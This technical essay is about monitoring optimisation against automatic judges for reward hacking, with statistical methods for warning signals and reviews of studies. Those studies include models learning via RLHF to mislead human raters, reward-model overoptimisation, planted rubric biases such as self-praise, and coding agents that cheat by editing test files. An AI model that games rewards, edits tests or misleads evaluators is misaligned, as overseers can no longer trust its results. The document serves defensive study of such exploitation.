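The programming task shows why an agreement curve would miss this. The automatic judge's reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests people wrote for themselves. That reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. Actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. The reward had the higher correlation because people also relied on simple tests.

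Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned whether the training was typical. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward models never saw the passage. Because the model usually couldn't find the answer and the reward models couldn't check it against the passage, the model had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

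Chandna and colleagues used the original set-up with the general reward model and reproduced the rise in reward without a gain in accuracy. They then switched to a newer model, restored the passages for both the model and the reward model, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the passages again, the newer model learned little, but they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. The missing passages therefore explain much of the lost learning, but perhaps not all of the original effect.

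The critics re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. A brief search found no other replication. The critics accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend the design as realistic because many developers shorten long inputs and real evaluators can't check every reference.

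The dispute is about how often normal training produces misleading answers. The measurements of how people judged those answers are still valid, and they show that raters can become less accurate as the material changes. The flaw that Chandna and colleagues found could also occur in an archive. For example, a judge that is given only the first 500 words of each story can't penalise a bad ending, and hurried raters may not reach the ending either.

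Expert verification can check for this. At each checkpoint, specialists with no time limit assess a random sample of the stories that ordinary raters have already scored, without seeing those scores. Experts may be stricter from the start, so the change in the gap between the two groups' scores matters more than its size. Suppose both groups give the initial story archive a mean of 5.0, but ordinary raters give the final one 6.1 and experts give it 5.5. Then more than half of the improvement that the ordinary raters reported was probably their own error. Stories have no answer key, but experts can look for objective faults, such as a plot that contradicts itself or a passage copied from a published book.

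## How many ratings and how many looks a warning needs

Even a well-designed agreement curve moves by chance, because people can rate only a sample of the stories at each checkpoint. Suppose the search judge agrees with people on 80% of story pairs at generation 0 and 70% at generation 100. The drop could be a warning or a sampling accident, depending on how many pairs people compared and how often the designers checked.

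### Detecting a fall from 80% to 70%

The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. It raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed, and detects a real fall of the stated size in 80% of cases. With n independent comparisons at each checkpoint, the calculation takes three steps:

1. If nothing has changed, both checkpoints share an agreement rate of about 75%, and the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25/n) = 0.612/√n. The test gives an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.96 of these.
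2. If agreement really fell from 80% to 70%, the measured fall varies around 0.10 with a standard error of √((0.16 + 0.21)/n) = 0.608/√n. For 80% power, 0.10 must lie 0.84 of these above the alarm level.
3. So 0.10 = (1.96 × 0.612 + 0.84 × 0.608)/√n, which gives √n = 17.1 and n ≈ 293.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a slightly simpler formula that uses the second standard error in both steps. It yields 291 comparisons per checkpoint. With only 100, the test would miss the fall almost two times in three. Detecting a fall to 75% takes about 1,094 comparisons per checkpoint, and detecting a fall to 60% takes about 81.

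Extra ratings at generation 0 are worth collecting if the designers plan to compare many later checkpoints with it. If the starting rate were known exactly, each later checkpoint would need only about 137 comparisons.

Detecting growth in the signed gap takes far fewer ratings. Suppose judge scores and human ratings each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.6. The difference between them on one story then has a variance of 0.8, and about 50 stories per checkpoint are enough to detect a half-point increase in the gap. If the judge and the raters scored different stories, detecting the same increase would take about 126 stories per checkpoint. Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever two sets of scores cover the same items.

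### Stories from the same lineage

These numbers assume that every comparison adds independent information, but stories in an archive often share an ancestor. If the judge overrates a phrase they inherited, it will repeat the mistake on all of them. Stories from the same prompt also resemble each other, and one rater's tastes affect every pair that rater reads.

For groups of m comparisons whose results have a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of the average grows by the design effect,

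design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With lineages of ten and a correlation of 0.2 within each lineage, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The number of comparisons needed rises from 293 to about 820, and a sample of 293 gives only as much information as about 105 independent comparisons.

Miller measured this effect in real tests of language models. In MGSM, a mathematics test, each question appears in ten languages, and allowing for this grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large. That corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. In DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large. These results show that a correlation of 0.2 is not extreme, although the groups contain test questions rather than related stories.

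Rating more stories from the same lineages soon adds little. The comparisons from one lineage are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, or five when ρ is 0.2, so 20 lineages can provide the equivalent of at most 100. Taking three comparisons per lineage instead of ten lowers the design effect to 1.4 and the total number of comparisons needed to about 410, but it raises the number of lineages needed from 82 to 137.

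A simple random sample from a large archive estimates the agreement rate in that archive without the penalty for lineages. The penalty applies when the designers want to know how the judge handles the kind of story this search produces, including stories from lineages that happened to die out.

Correlation between results from the same rater reduces precision in both cases. If each of ten raters judges 30 pairs and results from the same rater correlate at only 0.05, the design effect is 2.45. Giving every rater the same number of pairs from both checkpoints helps, because a rater's consistent preference then affects both rates and largely cancels out of the difference.

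Designers need to record each story's parents from the start to measure the correlation. When a language model writes a story from three examples, the new story has three parents, so lineages merge and designers have to decide how far back to count shared ancestors. Resampling whole lineages rather than single comparisons then gives a confidence interval that accounts for the dependence. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for these calculations, with clustered standard errors, paired comparisons and power analysis.

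### One run or the method

All the stories in one run share a starting archive and a history of random choices, so even a perfect measurement of that run is weak evidence of what the search method usually does. Suppose agreement falls by 10, 3, 8, −1 and 5 points in five runs that differ only in their random seeds. The average fall is 5 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 10.3, which includes zero. Someone who had run only the first seed would have reported a 10-point fall.

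For claims about the method, the runs are the independent units, so a fixed number of ratings gives more evidence when spread over more runs. Attributing exploitation to one feature of the method also requires runs without that feature, preferably from the same starting archives.

Recent studies of judges often rely on a single run. Wahi warns against treating any of his results as significant at a stated confidence level, although repeating an unchanged set of tests typically changed a result by at most one case. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what judges need to see, also lists several of its feedback loops as single runs.

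### False alarms from repeated looks

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the designers use it once. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Testing 20 cells at each of 20 checkpoints makes 400 tests, which would produce 20 false alarms on average at the 5% significance level. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* acknowledges inspecting 22 subsets of its data without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the subsets really differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at that level would be 68%.

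The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 checkpoints, each test then uses a 0.25% level, and detecting the fall from 80% to 70% takes about 558 independent comparisons per checkpoint instead of 293.

Looks at one run aren't independent, though, because neighbouring checkpoints share many elites and every comparison with generation 0 uses the same starting sample. If the later samples are completely fresh and as large as the starting one, the shared starting sample alone lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 64% to about 42%.

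But the false alarms now tend to cluster. If the starting sample happened to contain easy pairs, every later checkpoint will look worse, so three alarms in a row may all result from that one sample. Dividing the 5% by 20 still keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%, but it is stricter than necessary, and it ignores that a real decline would usually persist from one checkpoint to the next.

### A cumulative-sum chart

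A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from successive looks. Suppose a large set of ratings has shown that agreement starts at 80%, and the designers want to detect a fall to 70%. Raters make 100 fresh, independent comparisons at each look.

1. Set a reference level halfway between the two rates, at 75%, and start the total at zero.
2. At each look, subtract the measured agreement from 75 and add the result to the total.
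3. If the total is negative, reset it to zero, so that a long good period can't hide a later decline.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 8.

For example:

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 81% | 78% | 76% | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The alarm comes at the sixth look. Separate tests at each look, corrected for 20 looks, would not have raised an alarm by then, because they require a rate below 68% and none of the six rates is that low.

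A CUSUM controls the average run length, which is the mean number of looks before a false alarm when nothing has changed. With these settings, it is about 370 looks. The chance of a false alarm in a search with 20 looks is about 5%, but a chart that runs forever will eventually give one. When agreement falls to 70%, the alarm takes 2.2 looks on average, or about 220 comparisons. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

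The figures are sensitive to their assumptions. If the true starting rate is 78% instead of 80%, the average run length drops below 100. If the comparisons come from lineages with a design effect of 2.8, each look needs 280 comparisons to match the precision of 100 independent ones. Errors that persist from one look to the next also accumulate in the total, though less so if raters judge pairs from the replacements made since the last look instead of the same elites again. *E-detectors* (2022) describes CUSUM-like charts that control the average run length without requiring independent data or a known distribution.

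### A confidence sequence

Some designers want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the search runs. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) develop confidence sequences for this purpose in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one sample size chosen in advance. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, an analyst can therefore keep checking and stop whenever the data suggest it, and the chance of a false alarm stays within the limit.

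For agreement, one standard version works as follows:

1. After each batch, average all n comparisons made so far.
2. Put an interval around the average with a half-width of

   σ × √((n + r) × ln((n + r)/(r × 0.05²))) / n,

   where σ is the standard deviation of a single comparison and r is a constant, fixed in advance, that determines the sample sizes at which the interval is tightest.
3. Raise an alarm when the whole interval lies below the starting rate, or below that rate minus a tolerance.

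When each result is either agreement or disagreement, setting σ = 0.5 makes the guarantee exact. Setting σ = 0.4, the standard deviation at 80% agreement, gives narrower but approximate intervals. With σ = 0.4 and r = 60, the half-width after 300 comparisons is 7.1 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for an ordinary interval.

If agreement were 70% from the first comparison, a typical run would exclude 80% after about 204 comparisons, whereas an ordinary interval would do so after about 81. Detection takes longer when the decline starts late, because the average still includes the earlier comparisons, when agreement was higher. If agreement falls to 70% after 1,000 comparisons at 80%, detecting the fall takes about 500 more comparisons, more than twice as many as the CUSUM needs.

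*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes the same trade-off in general: methods that limit the false-alarm probability often detect a change later than methods that control the average run length. A CUSUM is usually better for a search of fixed length where an alarm leads someone to read the newest stories. A confidence sequence suits a search with no planned end, or one where an alarm stops an expensive run. Both guarantees fail if the designers tune the search judge on the ratings and then reuse those ratings to test for a change.

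### Combining a few ratings with many scores

Human ratings are expensive, but the judge can score every story. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two without having to trust the judge. To estimate what people would think of all the stories on average, take the judge's mean over the many unrated stories and subtract its average error on the few that people rated:

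estimate = (judge's mean on N unrated stories) − (judge's mean − human mean on n rated stories).

Suppose the judge gives 2,000 unrated stories a mean score of 8.4. People rate another 100, and on those the judge's mean is 8.5 and the human mean is 6.2. The judge overrates these stories by 2.3 points on average, so the estimated human mean is 8.4 − 2.3 = 6.1. This is slightly below the raters' mean of 6.2 because the judge happened to score the 100 stories a little higher on average than the 2,000.

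The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human)/n + variance of judge/N).

If the judge's scores follow the human ratings closely, their difference varies less than the ratings themselves and the interval is narrower than with ratings alone. If they don't, it can be wider. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on unrated stories − judge's mean on rated stories).

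A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is the covariance between judge scores and human ratings, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's scores. With 100 rated and 2,000 unrated stories, and standard deviations of 1 for both judge and raters, the half-widths are:

| Method | Judge–human correlation of 0.70 | Judge–human correlation of 0.28 |
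| --- | --- | --- |
| Human ratings alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Original method | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| With the best weight | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The method requires the rated stories to be a random sample from the same population as the unrated ones. In the earlier example with three score bands, the judge overrated stories by 1.52 points on average, but by 2.0 in the top band. If people rated only stories from that band, the estimate would be almost half a point too low. A sample with equal numbers from each band must be weighted as before.

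### Why a judge saves at most half the ratings

With unlimited judge scores and the best weight, the share of human ratings saved equals the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better when both scores are yes-or-no and people rate a simple random sample. They also show that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, the squared correlation is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the human ratings.

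This result applies to an agreement curve. The system under evaluation is the search judge, which has to pick the story people prefer from each pair. The held-out judge can check thousands of those picks, and people check a few. When the two judges disagree about a pair, exactly one of them is right. If the held-out judge is no more accurate overall than the search judge, it is wrong in at least half of these cases, so a disagreement is weak evidence against the search judge.

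The actual saving may be much smaller than the limit:

| Search judge's accuracy | Held-out judge's accuracy | Correlation of their errors | Human comparisons saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 26% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.35 | 15% |
| 70% | 70% | 0.35 | 7% |
| 80% | 95% | 0 | 73% |

Late in a search, the remaining pairs are often hard for both judges, as in the third row. The same happens with scores. If the correlation with people falls from 0.70 to 0.28, the largest possible saving falls from 49% to 8%, whether the cause is exploitation or a narrower range of stories. Designers who set their rating budget by the savings in early generations will have too few ratings at the end.

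High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human ratings needed, either. If people accept 95% of the stories, a judge that accepts a random 95% reaches the 90.5% chance agreement mentioned earlier, but just as many human ratings are needed with its verdicts as without them.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark. With yes-or-no scores, the saving exceeded half only when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead increased the saving somewhat, and brought it slightly above half for a model about 5% less accurate than its judge. The limit doesn't hold when judging is much easier than the task itself, or when designers can train a specialised judge. The last row of the table shows what a specialised judge could achieve, but nobody has an answer key for training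 a judge of stories.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine this kind of estimate with a confidence sequence in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. At each step they had one human-labelled example and 15 model-labelled ones. In a question-answering test, they introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate since the start crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm near step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. The alarm came earlier with more accurate labelling models, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1.

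The saving of about 30 labels is modest, and the delay is long even though Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% total chance of a false alarm by default. A 5% limit would lengthen it. But their method remains valid when the labelling model gets worse, because fresh human labels correct it at every step.

### Old ratings and new exploits

It is tempting to save money by measuring the judge's errors once, early in the search, and using the same correction throughout. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction of this kind for yes-or-no judgments, with a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If p is the share of stories the judge accepts, q₁ the share of good stories it accepts and q₀ the share of bad stories it rejects, the estimated share of good stories is

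(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The formula still works if the share of good stories changes, provided q₀ and q₁ stay the same. A successful exploit changes q₀, because the judge starts accepting bad stories it would have rejected before.

Suppose 40% of the stories are good throughout the search. At generation 0, the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and rejects 70% of the bad ones, so it accepts 54% overall. By generation 100, an exploit has spread. The judge still accepts 90% of the good ones but rejects only 40% of the bad ones, so it accepts 72% overall.

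| Estimate at generation 100 | Share of good stories |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues' formula with the generation-0 error rates | 70% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the generation-0 labels | 58% |
| Either correction with fresh labels | 40% |

Someone relying on the second row would report a corrected improvement of 30 points when the stories hadn't improved at all. A confidence interval around the 70% would not reveal the problem, since it accounts only for sampling error.

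Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such an error in real data when comparing two models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. Applying one set of error rates to both made the more accurate model look 33 points worse with one judge and 22 points worse with another, and the 95% intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Using separate labels for each model with the weighted prediction-powered method gave the right direction but overstated the difference, at 14.9 and 13.7 points. Fiedler compared different models rather than generations of a search, but a late archive may differ from an early one in the same way.

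*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. This could help when designers know roughly how high those rates can get, but a new exploit may push them past limits that people set using early stories.

Sometimes the judge isn't worth using. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on chatbot comparisons and found that, for the same number of human labels, the labels alone gave a more precise estimate than using them to correct any of the judges. On an easier benchmark, adding GPT-4.1-mini did make the estimate more precise.

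Fiedler recommends reporting q₀, q₁ and Youden's J (q₀ + q₁ − 1) with confidence intervals, and checking whether J differs between the things being compared. In the example, J falls from 0.6 to 0.3. In an archive, besides bearing on the correction, a fall in J across generations means that the judge has become worse at telling good stories from bad ones. Detecting that fall requires fresh human labels for both good and bad stories at each checkpoint.

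## Testing the warning signals on known flaws and reading them together

When the held-out mean levels off in a real search, the search may have found an exploit, or the stories may have stopped improving. The designers can't confirm which happened, so they never learn how often their alarms are right. To measure this, they need trials in which they know the answer beforehand.

Some of those trials should contain no exploitation. Suppose a signal raises an alarm in 80% of runs with exploitation and in 10% of clean ones. If half of all runs contain exploitation, 89% of the alarms are correct, but if only one run in 20 contains it, 30% of the alarms are correct.

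### A stronger model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the scores of a reward model (a language model trained to output a score) as the truth. This gold model had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger because human preferences are too complex for a model of limited size to capture, and a small proxy of a large gold model has a similar handicap.

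Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The gold score then follows

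R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it wears off.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The number of candidates, n, determines d, because the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and falls only to 1.16 by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then successfully tested it on up to 60,000.

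Best-of-n sampling resembles an archive search with a fixed generator, except that it draws each sample independently. An archive search builds on earlier winners, as reinforcement learning does, so it can probably move further from the generator's usual stories than best-of-n sampling can, even with a large n.

Independent errors alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. When errors are unrelated to quality and both are normally distributed, as in the earlier model of 100 candidates for one cell, a fixed share of each gain in score is a gain in quality. Larger errors shrink that share but never make it negative, so quality still rises, though more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores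 after extra length stops helping. A falling held-out mean is evidence of this kind of breakdown, whereas one that rises more slowly than the score can result from selection on independent errors.

To test warning signals this way, the designers of a story archive would need a strong model to stand in for the human raters, a weak one as the search judge and another as the held-out judge. They would note the generation at which the stand-in's mean score peaks and count how many generations later each signal triggers. They could vary the severity by changing the size of the search judge, since larger proxies led to higher gold scores and slower declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. Versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters ended up with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

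This design can't represent the stand-in's own mistakes, because it treats whatever the stand-in prefers as quality. Answers like those that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge would count as successes. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people really want as their main limitation. They also trained their proxies directly on the gold model's choices, and a search judge trained without such choices may have quite different flaws.

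### A bias planted in the judge

Researchers can also plant a flaw of their own choosing. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL around two prompted judges. One scores each answer against a rubric, and the other only checks whether the answer has a certain feature. Training uses the sum,

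training score = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not),

so the researchers know at every step how much of the score comes from the bias. They tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed three-part format. Each feature had its own run on each of two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with a 4-billion-parameter model in training.

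The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues date the onset to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature both pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often.

| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detection agent | Fixed monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
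| Health, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Health, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Exploitation of a bias generally began sooner when the feature was already associated with successful answers, probably because training rewarded it along with them. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but this is based on only six runs.

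In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied flaws that real judges already have. Before training, they multiplied how often the model produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. But the flaws were so rare in the model's natural answers that the researchers had to fine-tune it to produce them more often, and runs without this step showed no exploitation. Planted trials can therefore make exploitation start sooner than it would in an ordinary run.

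Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted flaw is often the only rewarded answer among those the algorithm compares. For an archive, the corresponding product would be how often the generator produces a flaw times how often a story with that flaw wins a cell. Flawed stories should win most easily in cells where stories without the flaw score poorly, so designers have reason to check those cells first.

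The last two columns of the table come from a test of detectors. Wang and colleagues gave the detectors the training logs but hid the bonus and the separate rubric score. The detection agent, a language model with analysis tools, could compare early answers with late ones. The fixed monitor, also a language model, read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and couldn't compare steps. The agent found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. The monitor missed the exploitation in three runs, and showing it the training scores didn't help. General-purpose coding agents found exploitation in all six, but one placed the onset of self-praise on the health task at step 158, about 300 steps too early.

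These distances don't measure how late a live alarm would be, because the agent had the complete log and could trace a pattern it noticed late in training back to its beginning. Someone monitoring a search has only the log so far. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison gives no false-alarm rate. Even six detections out of six are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises false alarms in fewer than 5% of clean runs, researchers would need 59 clean runs with no alarms.

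The planted biases also show how an outside judge can fail. On IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, a model trained on instructions without a planted bias scored 33.3, and one trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a language-model judge, the first model scored 8.5 and the second 10.5, so designers who held out only that judge would have seen an improvement. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also favors what some of their models learned.

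A similar trial on a story archive could go as follows:

1. Choose a feature that a program can recognise and that doesn't improve a story, such as a closing sentence that praises it. Add 1 point to the search judge's score whenever it appears.
2. Run the search several times with the bonus and at least as often without it.
3. In another set of runs, give the held-out judge the same bonus. The gap between the judges should no longer reveal the flaw, but the human ratings should.
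4. In a further set, let a coin toss decide the bonus each time the judge scores a story. Re-scoring should expose the lucky scores, and the other signals should stay quiet.
5. Record when the feature reaches a fifth of the cells and when each signal raises an alarm. Report the detection rate, the median delay and the false alarms in clean runs.

One run per setting isn't enough, because the result can depend on the random seed. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge against which training collapsed with five of ten seeds. They also describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted triggers in arithmetic tasks. One trigger drove accuracy down from 85.6% to 0.6%, another left it stuck at 64.3%, and the model never exploited one that worked only half the time. Random errors can do much less damage. In another study they review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered final accuracy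 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. An alarm that treats random errors the same as exploitable ones would often go off when little is wrong.

Planted trials can't represent a flaw nobody thought to plant, and this is their main weakness. In CHERRL, each feature was easy to describe, earned the same bonus every time and was the only planted bias in its run. A real exploit may be a style that is hard to define and helps some stories more than others, and several exploits may spread at once. A detector that finds every planted phrase could miss them all. It helps if one person plants the flaws and another builds the detector, but the trial still tests only flaws that somebody thought of.

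Letting the system find its own ways to cheat avoids part of this problem. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents an environment where they could easily cheat, for instance by editing the files that test the code, and checked three kinds of detector against human review. A language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. This approach depends on reviewers recognising the cheating, which is probably easier in code than in a story.

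### Changes that shouldn't affect quality

In an invariance test, the designers alter a story in a way that should not affect its quality, then see whether the score changes. This requires neither a second judge nor a planted flaw. Afrin and Shihab describe stress tests of this kind by Akter and colleagues (2026), which use controlled changes to separate improvements in content from sensitivity to exploitable features. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained against a judge of reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers.

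Rephrasing may lower the score of any text, exploited or not, so the initial archive needs the same treatment as the final one. The share of the improvement that depends on wording is then

1 − (growth of the mean score after rewriting / growth before rewriting).

In the invented story archive, the search judge's fresh mean rose from 5.0 to 8.4. If plainer versions of the same stories scored 4.9 and 7.2, the growth would shrink from 3.4 points to 2.3, so 32% of it would depend on wording. Repeatable errors account for 2.3 of the original 3.4 points, and the wording test would reveal 1.1 points of that error. Theemaining 1.2 points could come from plot devices that the judge overrates however the story is worded.

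Unlike the gap between two judges' scores, this test can expose an error that both judges share. If both overrate long, polished sentences, shortening the sentences lowers both scores. Scores alone can't reveal such an error, so we also have to assume that the rewriting doesn't make the text worse.

The assumption that rewording leaves quality unchanged is doubtful in fiction, because wording is part of the quality. If a rewrite makes good prose flat, the score will fall for a good reason and cause a false alarm. The designers can have people compare originals and rewrites blind, but with 100 pairs the 95% interval is about 10 percentage points either way, so they could miss a mild loss of quality. Smaller changes are safer, such as renaming the characters, altering the layout or deleting a sentence of self-praise from the story.

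*RubricRobustness* describes the reverse test, for judges that grade answers against lists of criteria. The test damages answers the judge has already scored by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. If the score doesn't fall, the judge isn't responding to whatever the damage destroyed. For a story archive, the designers could shuffle the scenes or cut the ending, again using stories from the initial archive for comparison. If removing the ending lowers an early story's score by 2 points but leaves a late story's score unchanged, the late story's score no longer depends on having a good ending.

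Both tests cover only the changes that somebody thinks of making. They also work on one story at a time, so they can't detect a fault in the archive as a whole, such as the same plot appearing in ten cells.

### Reading the signals together

The possible causes of a rising score produce different combinations of signals. The table shows the changes since generation 0 that each cause would produce on its own. All scores except the recorded one are fresh, and the last two columns compare the search judge with people.

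| Cause | Recorded score | Re-scored score | Held-out score | Signed human gap | Within-cell agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luck | Rises | Level | Level | Steady | Steady |
| Judge-specific exploitation | Rises | Rises | Level or falls | Grows | Falls while the exploit spreads |
| Shared exploitation | Rises | Rises | Rises | Grows | Falls while the exploit spreads |
| Saturation without exploitation | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off | Steady | Falls as stories become more alike |
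| Real improvement | Rises | Rises | Rises | Steady | Steady or slightly lower |
| Real improvement, raters become stricter | Rises | Rises | Rises | Grows | Steady |
| Real improvement, held-out judge can't recognise it | Rises | Rises | Level | Steady | Steady |
| Exploitation that also misleads the raters | Rises | Rises | Rises or level | Steady | Steady |

Some rows are hard to tell apart, especially with noisy data. The next table pairs each cause with the one it most resembles and gives a measurement that would distinguish them.

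| Cause | Nearest rival | Next measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luck | The judge changed before re-scoring | Re-score the random control sample of candidates. Its mean moves only if the judge changed. |
| Judge-specific exploitation | A held-out judge that can't recognise improvement | Have people compare old and new elites where the two judges disagree. Under exploitation, they mostly side with the held-out judge. |
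| Shared exploitation | Stricter raters | Have the current raters score early stories again, mixed with new ones. Stricter raters mark down both. |
| Saturation without exploitation | A judge that ranks the new stories badly | Take a fixed-range sample at both checkpoints. Under saturation, a point of judge score still predicts the same difference in human ratings. |
| Real improvement | Exploitation that also misleads the raters | Have specialists without a time limit check a sample. Real improvement survives the check. |
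| Stricter raters | Shared exploitation | Remove the suspected feature from new stories. The search judge's score falls sharply only under exploitation. |
| A held-out judge that can't recognise improvement | Judge-specific exploitation | Test the held-out judge on good and excellent stories from outside the search. If it scores them alike, it is at fault. |
| Exploitation that also misleads the raters | Real improvement | Count objective faults, such as contradictions in the plot. If they multiply while ratings rise, the raters are probably missing them. |

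Sometimes only the search judge saturates. Its scores reach the top of the scale while the stories keep improving, so the mean held-out and human scores continue to rise and the signed human gap shrinks.

Raters can also drift towards leniency. If they become more lenient by as much as the search judge overrates the stories, the human gap stays steady and the exploitation looks like real improvement. Rating early stories again would also reveal this drift.

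Designers shouldn't wait for most of the signals to agree before they act. When the search exploits a flaw that both judges share, neither the loss on re-scoring nor the gap between the judges changes. Only the human gap can then raise an alarm, so a rule that required two alarms out of three would never detect the exploitation. The three signals also aren't independent, because they are all calculated using the search judge's fresh mean. If an update to the judge raises its fresh scores by half a point, the loss on re-scoring shrinks and both gaps grow, even though the stories haven't changed.

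In practice several causes operate at once, so the question is how much each contributes. Take the second half of the search in the invented archive, with new figures for the recorded and human means at generation 50:

| Mean score | Generation 50 | Generation 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search judge, recorded | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Search judge, fresh | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Held-out judge | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Human raters | 6.2 | 6.1 |

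The recorded mean rose by 1.1 points, 0.2 of which was luck. The signed human gap grew by 1.0 point, from 1.3 to 2.3. The gap between the judges grew by 0.9 over the same period, so nearly all the new error is specific to the search judge. Most of the error that the judges share was already present by generation 50, when it was 0.7 points, and it had reached only 0.8 by the end.

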